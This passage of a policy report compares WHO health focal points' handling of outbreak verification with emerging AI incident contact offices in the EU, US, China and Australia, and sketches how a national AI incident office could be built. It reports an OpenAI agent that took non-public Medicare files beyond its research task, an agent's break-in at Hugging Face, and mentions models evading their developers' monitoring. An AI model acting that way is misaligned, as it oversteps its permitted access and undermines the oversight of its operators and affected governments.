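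Routine messages also test only part of the channel. When a measles patient has been on a flight, one health official emails another during office hours, and a trade minister is unlikely to ask to see the message first. A notification that could close export markets may need clearance from several ministries on a Saturday night. The traffic in Manila and Canberra is therefore good evidence that addresses work and that colleagues know each other, but weak evidence that a difficult notification will arrive on time.

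Talwar and Kirk want focal points to record why they report an event and to compare their decisions with those of other countries. With little extra work, focal points could also log when the national authorities first heard of each event, when they finished assessing it and when the message went to WHO. Researchers could then check whether the offices with the most everyday traffic are also the quickest in an emergency.

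## How focal points answer WHO's requests for verification

WHO often hears of an outbreak before the state reports it. It then asks the state whether the outbreak is real, and the state has 24 hours to respond. In 2025 WHO sent 255 such requests and received a response to 61% of them within 24 hours, according to Ramakrishnan, who takes the figures from the Director-General's report to the 2026 World Health Assembly. The 61% does not show how many responses contained any information about the outbreak.

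### From a news story to a request

WHO staff search news reports, social media, government websites and emails from partner organisations every day for signs of outbreaks. In the week of 15 to 21 June 2026, they scanned about 666,000 raw signals and picked out 36 signals or events, according to WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026).

*Global public health intelligence*, by Hamblion, Saad and colleagues at WHO (2023), describes how WHO handles a promising signal. An analyst compares it with other reports and past trends, and discusses it with specialists in the disease. The analyst can then drop it, watch it for up to a week or two, or treat it as a true signal and ask for verification. The 24-hour limit starts only when WHO sends a request, so response rates leave out any days WHO spends watching the signal.

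WHO can put informal questions to health officials, its country office, another United Nations agency or a partner organisation in the country. It sends formal verification requests to the focal point, whose reply is the state's official answer.

Hamblion and colleagues give an example that begins with an informal question. An analyst in Geneva reads an article about an unexpected number of deaths among people with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea in the north of an unnamed country. The illness could be cholera, but cholera is unusual there, and a high share of the patients have died. The analyst sends the question through the regional office to the country office, which talks to the health ministry and confirms the story the next day. The focal point then notifies WHO and adds that the outbreak is spreading.

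WHO sends no formal request in this example, so the event would count as a notification but not as a verification request. If country offices settle the easy questions this way, a larger share of the formal requests will concern hard ones. The response rate will then make cooperation between WHO and governments look worse than it is.

### The request on the duty officer's desk

Suppose WHO had sent the cholera question to the focal point as a formal request instead. The duty officer would at first know no more than the journalist. They would have to find out whether the hospital has these patients, how many have died, whether a laboratory has samples, and whether anyone who fell ill has crossed a border. The province may not have heard of the article, and other ministries may have to clear the reply.

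Officers get little practice at answering verification requests. If 255 requests a year were spread evenly over the 197 States Parties, each state would receive about 1.3, and each officer on a roster of six would open one every four to five years. But some offices get far more practice than others. Between 16 July 2023 and 31 March 2024, PAHO sent 22 requests to states in the Americas. Mexico received six, and 24 of the 35 states received none.

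An acknowledgement meets the 24-hour limit if the office has no information yet. The state must also provide the information WHO needs to assess the event, but Article 10 sets no separate time limit for this. The table shows how three replies to the cholera question might differ.

| Reply | What the focal point writes | What WHO can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | It has received the message and is asking the province. | Wait, knowing that somebody is working on the question |
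| Partial answer | The hospital has admitted 60 patients, nine of whom have died. The laboratory has no result yet. | Treat the outbreak as real, start assessing the risk and offer help with testing |
| Full answer | The laboratory has confirmed cholera. The reply gives cases by district, the likely source, the measures taken and any links abroad. | Judge the risk to other countries and prepare a posting for their focal points |

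A reply that the story is false also helps, because WHO can drop the signal or simply keep an eye on it.

A single response rate can hide these differences. For example, one focal point might acknowledge ten requests within an hour and never write again, while another sends ten full answers, each after 30 hours, with no earlier acknowledgement. If any reply within 24 hours counts as a response, the first office scores 100% and the second scores zero, even though only the second has told WHO anything about an outbreak. The second office would still do better to acknowledge requests first, since an acknowledgement takes a minute to write and lets WHO know the message arrived.

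### Four counts of requests and responses

The available figures come from two regions and from WHO as a whole. They count different things.

| Where and when | Requests | Response within a day | Response at any time | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Pacific, September 2006 to January 2017 | 13 | 8 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Americas, reported in September 2021 | 12 | About 4 | 8 | 4 |
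| Americas, July 2023 to March 2024 | 22 | Unknown | 19 | 3 |
| World, 2025 | 255 | About 156 | Unknown | Unknown |

The Western Pacific figure comes from the email archive that Li and Li analysed. They found 13 verification requests and evidence that focal points responded to eight of them (62%) within 24 hours. With so few requests, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 82%, even if the 13 were a random sample of a longer series.

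The requests were not a random sample, because WHO often sent its questions through its country offices and the mailbox does not contain those exchanges. The other five focal points may also have replied by telephone or through a country office. On the other hand, Li and Li counted any evidence of a response, so some of the eight may have only acknowledged the request. It is probably a coincidence that their 62% is so close to the worldwide 61% for 2025.

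The archive also contains 42 requests for further information that focal points sent to the WHO contact point, often after reading about an event in another country. That is more than three times the number of verification requests WHO sent them. Li and Li do not report how quickly WHO answered.

PAHO reported in September 2021 that national authorities in the Americas had been the first source of information on 51 of 73 events (70%). PAHO had learned of 12 others from the media and asked for verification of all 12. It received eight answers, which took from 0 to 28 days, with a median of 1.5 days. If PAHO counted in whole days, it received answers to four of the 12 requests (a third) within a day, and the other four answers took at least two days.

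The remaining four requests, first sent between 26 October 2020 and 14 January 2021, were still unanswered when PAHO reported. The median wait of 1.5 days excludes them, and counting them as still waiting raises the median for all 12 requests to at least two days. The requests came during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many focal points had more urgent work, although an acknowledgement would not have taken long.

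PAHO reports that countries answered 19 of the 22 requests, or 86%, from July 2023 to March 2024. This figure cannot be compared with the 61% for 2025, because PAHO counted answers that came at any time and gave no response times. All three unanswered requests had gone to Venezuela, and the other ten countries answered every request they received.

An outdated address probably doesn't explain Venezuela's silence. Like the other 34 states in the region, it confirmed or updated its focal point's contact details in early 2024. It also sent WHO its annual assessment of its own health capacities. A government can evidently complete routine paperwork and still not answer questions about outbreaks. PAHO does not say why Venezuela didn't respond.

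In 2025, states failed to respond in time to about 100 of WHO's 255 requests, and WHO has not said which states these were. The remedy depends on whether late responses come from a few governments or from many. If many focal points are slow, WHO can offer training and governments can shorten their clearance procedures, but neither will do much about a government that has decided not to answer.

### The requests that WHO has not explained

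At the World Health Assembly in May 2026, Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked WHO for more information on the verification requests that states had not addressed within 24 hours and on the reasons for the delays. Ramakrishnan also complains that this information is missing, and adds that the Director-General's report does not show whether states ever responded to these requests.

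Governments showed less interest. PHM (2026), a daily briefing by the People's Health Movement, which supported the statement by Medicus Mundi International, summarises the debate. Countries spoke about money, health capacities and their own emergencies, then noted the report by consensus. The briefing mentions no delegate asking about the late responses, but its compilers used an AI model to help condense observers' notes and may have lost a remark. Governments may hesitate to demand a list that could include them.

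The complaint is reasonable, because WHO must have recorded when responses arrived to calculate the 61%. Without naming countries, WHO could publish how many requests states acknowledged within a day, how many they answered with some information, and how many they never answered. The reasons for delay would be harder to collect, since only the focal points know them.

Publishing the 61% is nevertheless an improvement on the report for 2023, in which WHO mentioned delays without giving a rate.

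### China's answer of 3 January 2020

The exchange between WHO and China at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic shows that WHO may learn little from a reply even when it contains real information. The dates below come from WHO's public timeline of its pandemic response, and the contents of China's reply come from the outbreak report that WHO published on 5 January 2020.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
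| 31 December 2019 | WHO's country office in China found a statement on the website of Wuhan's health commission about cases of viral pneumonia. It sent a translation to the WHO contact point in Manila. |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information about the cases. |
| 2 January | WHO's representative in China wrote to the National Health Commission, repeated the request and offered help. |
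| 3 January | Chinese officials gave WHO information about the cases. |
| 5 January | WHO informed all focal points through the Event Information Site and published its first outbreak report. |

China answered WHO's 1 January request on 3 January, which was more than 24 hours later even though WHO's timeline does not give hours. New Year's Day is a public holiday in China, but that does not excuse the delay, because a focal point must be accessible at all times. The timeline does not mention an acknowledgement before 3 January. If the Chinese focal point sent one on the first day, the exchange would be classed as timely in a count of acknowledgements.

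China's answer had the form of a proper reply. China reported 44 patients with pneumonia of unknown cause, 11 of them severely ill, and described their symptoms. It said that all 44 were in isolation in Wuhan hospitals and that some had worked at a seafood market. It also said that investigators had found no evidence of significant spread from person to person and no infected health workers.

WHO learned from this answer that the outbreak was real and larger than the 27 cases in the Wuhan statement. The answer did not identify the cause, and it left unclear whether investigators had looked hard for spread between people and found none or had only begun to look. The word "significant" allowed for an unspecified amount of spread. WHO wrote in its outbreak report that it had too little information to determine the overall risk.

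The Chinese authorities answered on 3 January, identified a new coronavirus as the cause on 9 January, and publicly confirmed on 20 January that it spread between people. The same answer sent on 2 January would have met the time limit and reached WHO a day earlier. An answer on 3 January that explained what investigators had and had not checked could have helped WHO more, because WHO could then have warned other governments how weak the evidence against human spread was. The officials who wrote the answer may not have known much more, and the exchange alone does not prove that they withheld anything.

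The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's Director-General set up at the member states' request, reviewed these events in its 2021 report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*. The panel concluded that the alert system as a whole was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus, and recommended that WHO be able to publish information about outbreaks with pandemic potential immediately, without a government's approval. WHO would then depend less on the focal point's permission, but would still need somebody in the country to tell it what was happening.

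### Country offices as a second route

WHO has staff in 147 countries, territories and areas, according to Hamblion and colleagues. These staff help national authorities verify signals and explain the local context to colleagues in Geneva and the regional offices. WHO can also use its local staff and networks to verify a signal and report on an event while waiting for the state's official answer.

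When a focal point is slow, staff at the WHO country office can visit the ministry, find out who is holding the draft, or ask a hospital or partner organisation directly. They can also help write the official message, as WHO says it did with Bangladesh's Nipah notification in 2026. In the exchange with China, the country office found and translated the first public statement, and its representative repeated the request.

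A WHO country office cannot always get an answer quickly. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026, nine days passed between the office's first signal of Ebola and the government's report to WHO, partly because laboratory tests missed the virus, which no visit to the ministry could have prevented. The office in Beijing could pass on WHO's questions, but it could not make the Chinese authorities say more than they knew or wanted to share.

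The second route also depends partly on the first. A country office works with the consent of its host government and often speaks to the same officials the focal point must consult. If a minister forbids those officials to talk, both routes may fail. Where the country office reliably gets answers, the government has less reason to fix a weak focal point.

WHO also had staff in only 147 places, some of which may not be States Parties, so at least 49 of the 196 States Parties at the time had no WHO staff of their own. Ramakrishnan reports that WHO's emergency workforce has lost 23% of its staff, according to the independent committee that oversees WHO's emergency work. It is unclear how many of those staff worked in country offices.

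No published figure shows how many late answers the country offices make up for, but the possible benefit can be roughly estimated. In 2025, WHO had a response to about 156 of its 255 requests after one day. If country offices could confirm or dismiss half of the other 99 stories without the focal point's help, WHO would have a response or the office's own finding in about 205 cases, or 80% instead of 61%. If they could settle only a tenth, the share would rise to 65%.

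A system without such offices would lose these extra answers, and silence would be harder to interpret. If a focal point does not reply, the duty officer may be ill, the province may not have called back, a ministry may be blocking the draft, or there may be no outbreak. Somebody who knows the officials can often find out which by phone, whereas staff abroad can only send the request again. An international body for AI incidents with no staff in national capitals would have this problem from its first day, because it would have little way to find out why a national contact office was not answering.

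## The AI contact points that exist today

No international body receives governments' reports of AI incidents as WHO receives reports of outbreaks. Finland and Norway lead an initiative to create a body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed it and the European Union supports it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), but the United States opposes international regulation of AI. Governments can describe incidents in a common format, the *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025) from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The framework's 29 criteria are not binding, and it does not provide an office to receive the reports.

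National AI offices therefore cannot yet do a focal point's main job. The contact points that exist in December 2026 are mostly for regulating companies, and the only channel governments intend for emergencies is still being built.

### One contact per EU country

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides supervision between the European Commission and the member states (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3. National market surveillance authorities check most other AI systems. A country may have many of these authorities; Ireland, for example, gave the task to 15 existing bodies. Governments have reported around 2,000 such authorities to the Commission, according to the law firm CMS (*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*).

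A Spanish official with a warning for Ireland is unlikely to know which of the 15 bodies to write to. Article 70 of the Act therefore requires each state to choose one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact and to tell the Commission its choice. States also had to publish how to reach these offices "through electronic communication means" by 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Article 70*.

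Germany's single point of contact is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecommunications, energy and other networks. Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes the agency as the only contact for the Commission and for the single points of contact in other member states. The agency collects the names and email addresses of the other German authorities and passes them to the Commission. It also handles information from the AI Office and sends any reports required by the Act that the other authorities do not send directly.

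On paper this resembles a focal point, with one channel abroad and a duty to gather information at home. The two differ in how urgently messages must be handled. The German page gives a generic email address but no telephone number or hours, and Article 70 requires neither. If the Spanish official writes on a Friday night, the message can legally wait until Monday. Germany's health focal point, by contrast, is in a situation centre that must be accessible to WHO at all times.

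The choice of offices also suggests that governments had product rules in mind rather than emergencies. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed eight single points of contact. Three were communications regulators. The others were a consumer protection centre, a data protection commission, a supervisor of AI, an Irish minister and Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency. Only the Italian office specialises in cyberattacks, which have been the most serious AI incidents of 2026.

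The AI Office does not run an emergency line either, although it has opened several channels for complaints. One takes reports of suspected violations from the public, who must identify themselves. Another lets engineers and other insiders report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security. The Office could learn of an incident through either channel, but both exist to help it enforce the Act.

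### Designation since the August 2025 deadline

Most member states missed the deadline. The table draws on Pinto's *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025), the Portuguese newspaper ECO's article *Portugal is not alone*, the Commission's list, and a survey of national laws by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The latest figures come from the Armenian news site mitk.am's article *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026), which cites the Commission. *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vzglyad, attributes the same figures to Politico.

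| When | What the count covers | States (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Late July 2025 | Plans for national authorities were public, at least in draft | 14 |
| Just after the deadline | The state had named a market surveillance authority | 7 |
| April 2026 | The Commission listed a single point of contact | 8, three of them provisional |
| June 2026 | The state had designated both kinds of authority that the Act requires | 9 |
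| November 2026 | The state had made a final choice of authority | 11 |

The counts measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of the pace. ECO's count of seven states includes Spain, Slovenia and Luxembourg, whose choices the Commission still marked as provisional eight months later. It leaves out Denmark, although Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline. Removing the three provisional choices and adding Denmark gives about five states that met the deadline in full.

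Fifteen months after the deadline, ten states had made only provisional choices of authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had made none, although the sources disagree about Hungary, as the Future of Life Institute cites a government decree that appointed the minister for enterprise development. Eleven states had made final choices, so at most 11 had a single point of contact with full legal standing. The number could be lower because a state can choose its authorities before naming one of them as the contact.

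In April 2026 the Commission's list showed no contact for Denmark, whose law had named one eight months earlier, or for Finland, whose law had done so in January. Anyone relying on the list would have concluded that neither country had an office to contact. WHO's contact database had a similar weakness until focal points could correct their own entries.

Governments designated their health focal points more readily, probably in part because a letter was enough. An EU state must first decide who will regulate AI, which often takes an act of parliament. In Germany, for example, an earlier version of the Bundesnetzagentur's page *Single point of contact* listed the agency's tasks as subject to any different decision by the new government or parliament. The bill to settle the matter was still before parliament in June 2026.

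Unlike WHO, the Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that breaks EU law. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked it to do so. Proceedings may produce a designation, but they will not ensure that anyone can be reached at night.

### How incident reports travel in the EU

Reports of serious incidents need not go through the single point of contact. Under Article 73 of the Act, the company that supplies a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. That authority must notify the Commission immediately. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report directly to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 requires only that they report "without undue delay", but a voluntary code of practice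 sets deadlines in days.

| Type of incident | High-risk systems, to the national authority (Article 73) | Most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

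The limits start when the company becomes aware of the incident. Under Article 73, it may send an incomplete report first and the rest later, as a state can when it notifies WHO. The shortest limit is still twice the 24 hours that a state has to notify WHO, and a government hears of most incidents only after the company has looked into them.

National authorities will probably receive few reports for now. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For incidents like those of summer 2026, the developer's report to the AI Office is the one that matters.

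The AI Office can also request information, much as WHO requests verification, but from companies rather than governments. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Each request to the developer of a general-purpose model must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, whereas WHO cannot fine a state that answers vaguely.

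This arrangement works well when a regulator wants documents from a company it supervises, but less well when something happens in a hospital or a power station and the developer knows only some of the facts. The AI Office would then need somebody in the member state to find out what happened, and the single point of contact is the obvious office to ask. Article 70 sets no time limit for its reply.

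### State offices in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. A developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services already handles emergencies and runs a 24-hour warning centre, but the law does not direct developers to send their reports to that centre.

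From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act will require developers to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Developers can influence when that period starts, which is also the weakness of the 24-hour limit under the IHR. California's 15 days begin with the discovery, which leaves less room for argument but gives developers five times as long.

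Both offices are designed to receive reports from companies, not to exchange messages with other governments. California's office may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but the list doesn't include foreign governments. California's definition of a critical safety incident also sets a high threshold. Examples include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so raises the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that reads files on a foreign government's server without hurting anyone may well fall outside the definition.

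No federal office receives mandatory reports of this kind. The nearest is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the Commerce Department in 2025 made the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on frontier AI incidents. The slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), divide the subject into three activities:

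- information sharing, a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments;
- incident reporting, a formal notice that usually goes one way, from a company to an authority;
- incident response, the work of containing the harm, which needs communication in every direction.

The Californian and New York offices carry out the second activity. A health focal point combines reporting with some of the communication that a response needs. According to the slides, governments should not assume that a duty to report can replace the capability to respond. That is a fair criticism of any scheme that sends reports to an office that lacks the staff or powers to act on them.

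The slides also advise against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. This advice deserves more caution, because the slides present the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members would have to meet the deadlines, and because a government does not need a thorough analysis to take a server offline. A short first notice followed by a full report would let governments act quickly and give companies time for analysis.

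### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have discussed an emergency channel for AI since 2023. Their first formal talks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four people who attended as saying that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks, but changed its mind in spring 2026 after the developer Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that many officials regarded as a powerful cyberweapon.

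The United States and China announced the channel after their leaders met in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the American announcement on 26 September, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House statement describes a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese statement refers to "AI incidents". Both also provide for a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The next exchange is due by November according to Washington, and in November according to Beijing.

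The different terms may not matter, since both governments appear to mean the same technology. More importantly, the Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Neither statement named the offices at the two ends or specified a time limit or hours.

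The channel was still unfinished in mid-November. Russian state news agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing it so that either could promptly warn the other. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still called it proposed. No public report shows that either government has used it, although they could use a working channel without announcing it.

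Experts disagree about which incidents the US-China channel should cover. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, an article by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and wants both leaders to be told quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems.

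These thresholds would produce very different channels. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Many of those incidents could have met Triolo's test if they had happened in China, but few or none would have met Chan's. A channel used only for disasters would give its staff little practice. It would resemble the duty to notify WHO, under which an average state in the Western Pacific made about one notification every three years. But two rivals may not want to tell each other about every minor intrusion, because each report shows what their models can do.

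Triolo also says that each government must first require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, or it will have nothing to pass on. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and provide technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. In the United States, the reporting requirement so far depends on a few state laws.

### OpenAI's email to Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending obtained non-public files from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, learned of the breach from an email. On 23 November, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about what happened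 next. The dates below come from those documents, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, and are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 a.m. (18 June in universal time) | The agent accessed the files. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident. |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address for security tip-offs from the public. |
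| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff found the email in a daily check of the mailbox. |
| 14 September | After the weekend, the agency's security team began to check the claim. |
| 15 September | The team confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, at 5.26 p.m., and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. |
| 17 September | The agency briefed the responsible minister's advisers. |
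| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach. |

The prime minister's office therefore heard about the agent's action 92 days after it happened. OpenAI apparently did not notice it for the first 54 days. The company then waited 29 days before writing to anyone in Australia, and the Australian government took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

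A contact office could have shortened those nine days. Services Australia has a cyber security centre staffed around the clock, but the email sat unread for 35 and a half hours in a mailbox that other staff checked once a day. The agency then lost a weekend before its security team began work. Under the 48-hour limit that national health authorities have for assessing an urgent event, it would have finished its assessment on Sunday.

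The email also reached people who saw the incident as an ordinary software problem. OpenAI had described a security vulnerability, and the agency rated the impact as low. On 19 September someone in the minister's office texted to ask whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. It had not, because its staff had concentrated on verifying the breach and repairing the damage. The minister's office suggested informing the institute on the Monday, since "we will get asked when they were advised". An office responsible for AI incidents would more likely have understood on the first day that a company's agent had broken into a government system without being told to.

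Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" and that it notified the government in an unacceptable way, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The first complaint is hard to dispute, but the second is only partly fair. OpenAI used the address that the agency provides for reporting security weaknesses, and no published account mentions an office that Australia had set up to receive news of AI incidents. Still, a company of its size could have telephoned when nobody replied.

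The lack of an office is harder to blame for the 29-day delay. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned "that it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The same principle applies to states under the IHR. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

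OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately and to keep them updated, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). That promise binds only OpenAI, and the company can revise it. The Australian government is considering a law that would make such reports compulsory, and Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would welcome one. A legal deadline would address the 29-day delay. To shorten the nine days that followed, the law would also have to name the office that receives the reports, and that office would need someone to read them overnight.

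The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable" at the hearing, but the committee does not appear to have published any findings on it by the end of November. The government has set up a taskforce to investigate questions including whether anyone broke the law. New AI safety legislation could follow in 2027.

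## How a national AI incident contact office could be built

Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from an email to a mailbox for tip-offs. A government that wants to learn of such incidents sooner needs an office to receive reports of them, and the same office could warn other countries when an incident harms them. Existing proposals each describe only part of such an office.

### Proposals for contact, reporting and escalation

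In late 2025, TIME published the call for every country to have an AI emergency contact point. Naked Capitalism's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025) described the article as new that December. Jon Truby, who wrote the TIME article, holds a UNESCO chair in AI law and sustainability at the National University of Singapore, according to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*.

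Truby points to treaties on cybercrime, which set up contact points so that police forces can help each other at short notice. He also wants governments to agree on a definition of an AI emergency, a severity scale, a global coordinator, a common reporting system, and backup communications, such as radio, for when ordinary networks fail. The United Nations would oversee all this. His definition covers events in which officials only suspect AI played a part, so they need not wait for forensic proof. But he writes only one sentence about the national contact point, and does not explain who would staff it or what it could do without a minister's permission.

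Naked Capitalism, a finance blog, objected that the article treats panic as the main danger, rather than breakdowns that nobody can easily repair. The objection is partly fair, because a contact office cannot repair a power grid and can only make sure that the people who can know they are needed.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) covers an earlier step, the developer's report to its own government. Before releasing an advanced model, the developer would write a "national security case", an evidence-backed argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk of, for example, a large cyberattack. Any event that weakens a claim in this document would count as an incident. If the developer had claimed that its model cannot help a non-expert attack an electricity substation, and then discovered somebody using it for that purpose, it would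 have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. Both sides would have designated contacts. The developer would phone a line or send a short form to a mailbox, both monitored around the clock. The form would cover what happened, what the effects were and what the developer had done about it.

Ortega takes the deadline from American rules for other dangerous industries. Nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report, depending on severity. Laboratories have 24 hours after an organism escapes containment, and airlines must report accidents immediately. Ortega acknowledges a flaw in the definition of an incident, since a developer that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report, and suggests that the government review each document before release. The proposal covers only models that the public can already use, so the rule as written might well have missed the break-in at Hugging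 Face, which happened during a test.

Gomez and colleagues wrote their criteria for the decision that follows, whether an incident concerns other countries. An official would work through eight questions in order:

1. Did AI contribute to the incident?
2. Is the incident within scope, or does it concern an excluded field such as military use?
3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Does it belong to a pattern of related incidents?
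5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is it?
6. Could it spread across borders?
7. Could it do irreversible harm abroad?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other developers or countries may share?

The outcome is an international escalation, an alert that offers information or help, or no action. Officials escalate immediately if an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if somebody has stolen the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a dangerous model, or if a system has evaded its developer's control. They should not wait for confirmed harm in these cases. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that there is little time to intervene and no single actor can see the whole path from the model to the harm.

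The team tried the criteria on ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, including a campaign in which state-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. Two led to an alert and three to no action. One of the three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI. Under Truby's definition, suspicion might have been enough to tell other governments about such a plot. A duty officer will seldom have proof either way, so an alert marked "AI suspected" seems a sensible compromise. The test was small, and the people who wrote the criteria also judged the incidents. The paper also leaves open which institutions would apply the criteria and who would approve the resulting message.

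### Mandate and location

An office that avoided the health focal points' known weaknesses would need nine parts, from a legal mandate to surprise tests. The focal points are a better guide to some parts than to others. Calls go unanswered for much the same reasons in any ministry, but AI developers differ from hospitals, so lessons about working with hospitals may not apply to them.

The legal mandate should require other departments to answer the office's questions within a fixed time, specify who approves its messages, and name the authorities that act on a warning from abroad. The Future Society's *AI security policy* gives a reason to name those authorities: some laws now require incident reports, but no American federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The IHR give focal points tasks but few powers, and successive review committees criticised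 their lack of authority. This is strong evidence that a government should settle the office's powers when it creates the office, but weaker evidence that it should do so by statute, because nobody has compared focal points that have a statute with those that do not. Alternatively, ministries could sign a written agreement, which could take effect within weeks while parliament works on a law.

In many countries, the most practical location is the national cybersecurity centre, because it often has staff at night and cyberattacks have been the most serious AI incidents of 2026. The focal points' record offers little evidence on which ministry is best. It offers more support for attaching the office to a desk that is already staffed at night, as the American focal point is. A cybersecurity centre may overlook incidents outside its field, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological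 weapon.

A government could instead choose its civil protection centre, as Germany did for health. The staff there would know less about computers but are used to handling all kinds of alarms. China may be moving in this direction. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities are extending the country's general emergency framework to advanced AI, although they have yet to work out how its prevention and warning phases would operate.

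### The duty desk and its experts

The host's night staff would answer the telephone and connect the caller to an AI duty officer on call. The officer would have a back-up, a shared mailbox and a log of earlier decisions. A separate desk would need about five more full-time staff. The office should take particular care with its telephone line, because WHO reached only 64% of participating focal points by telephone in its Western Pacific exercises, while email almost always worked. There is strong reason to apply this lesson to AI, since it concerns rosters and telephone numbers rather than disease. A country without a suitable night desk could use the on-call officer alone.

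AI incidents add another reason to insist on the telephone, because an agent that has entered a government network may be able to read or block its email. But a caller could be an impostor with a synthetic voice, so the duty officer should hang up and call back on a number from a directory that the governments have exchanged in advance. Truby's proposal that governments register trusted senders serves a similar purpose for messages to the public.

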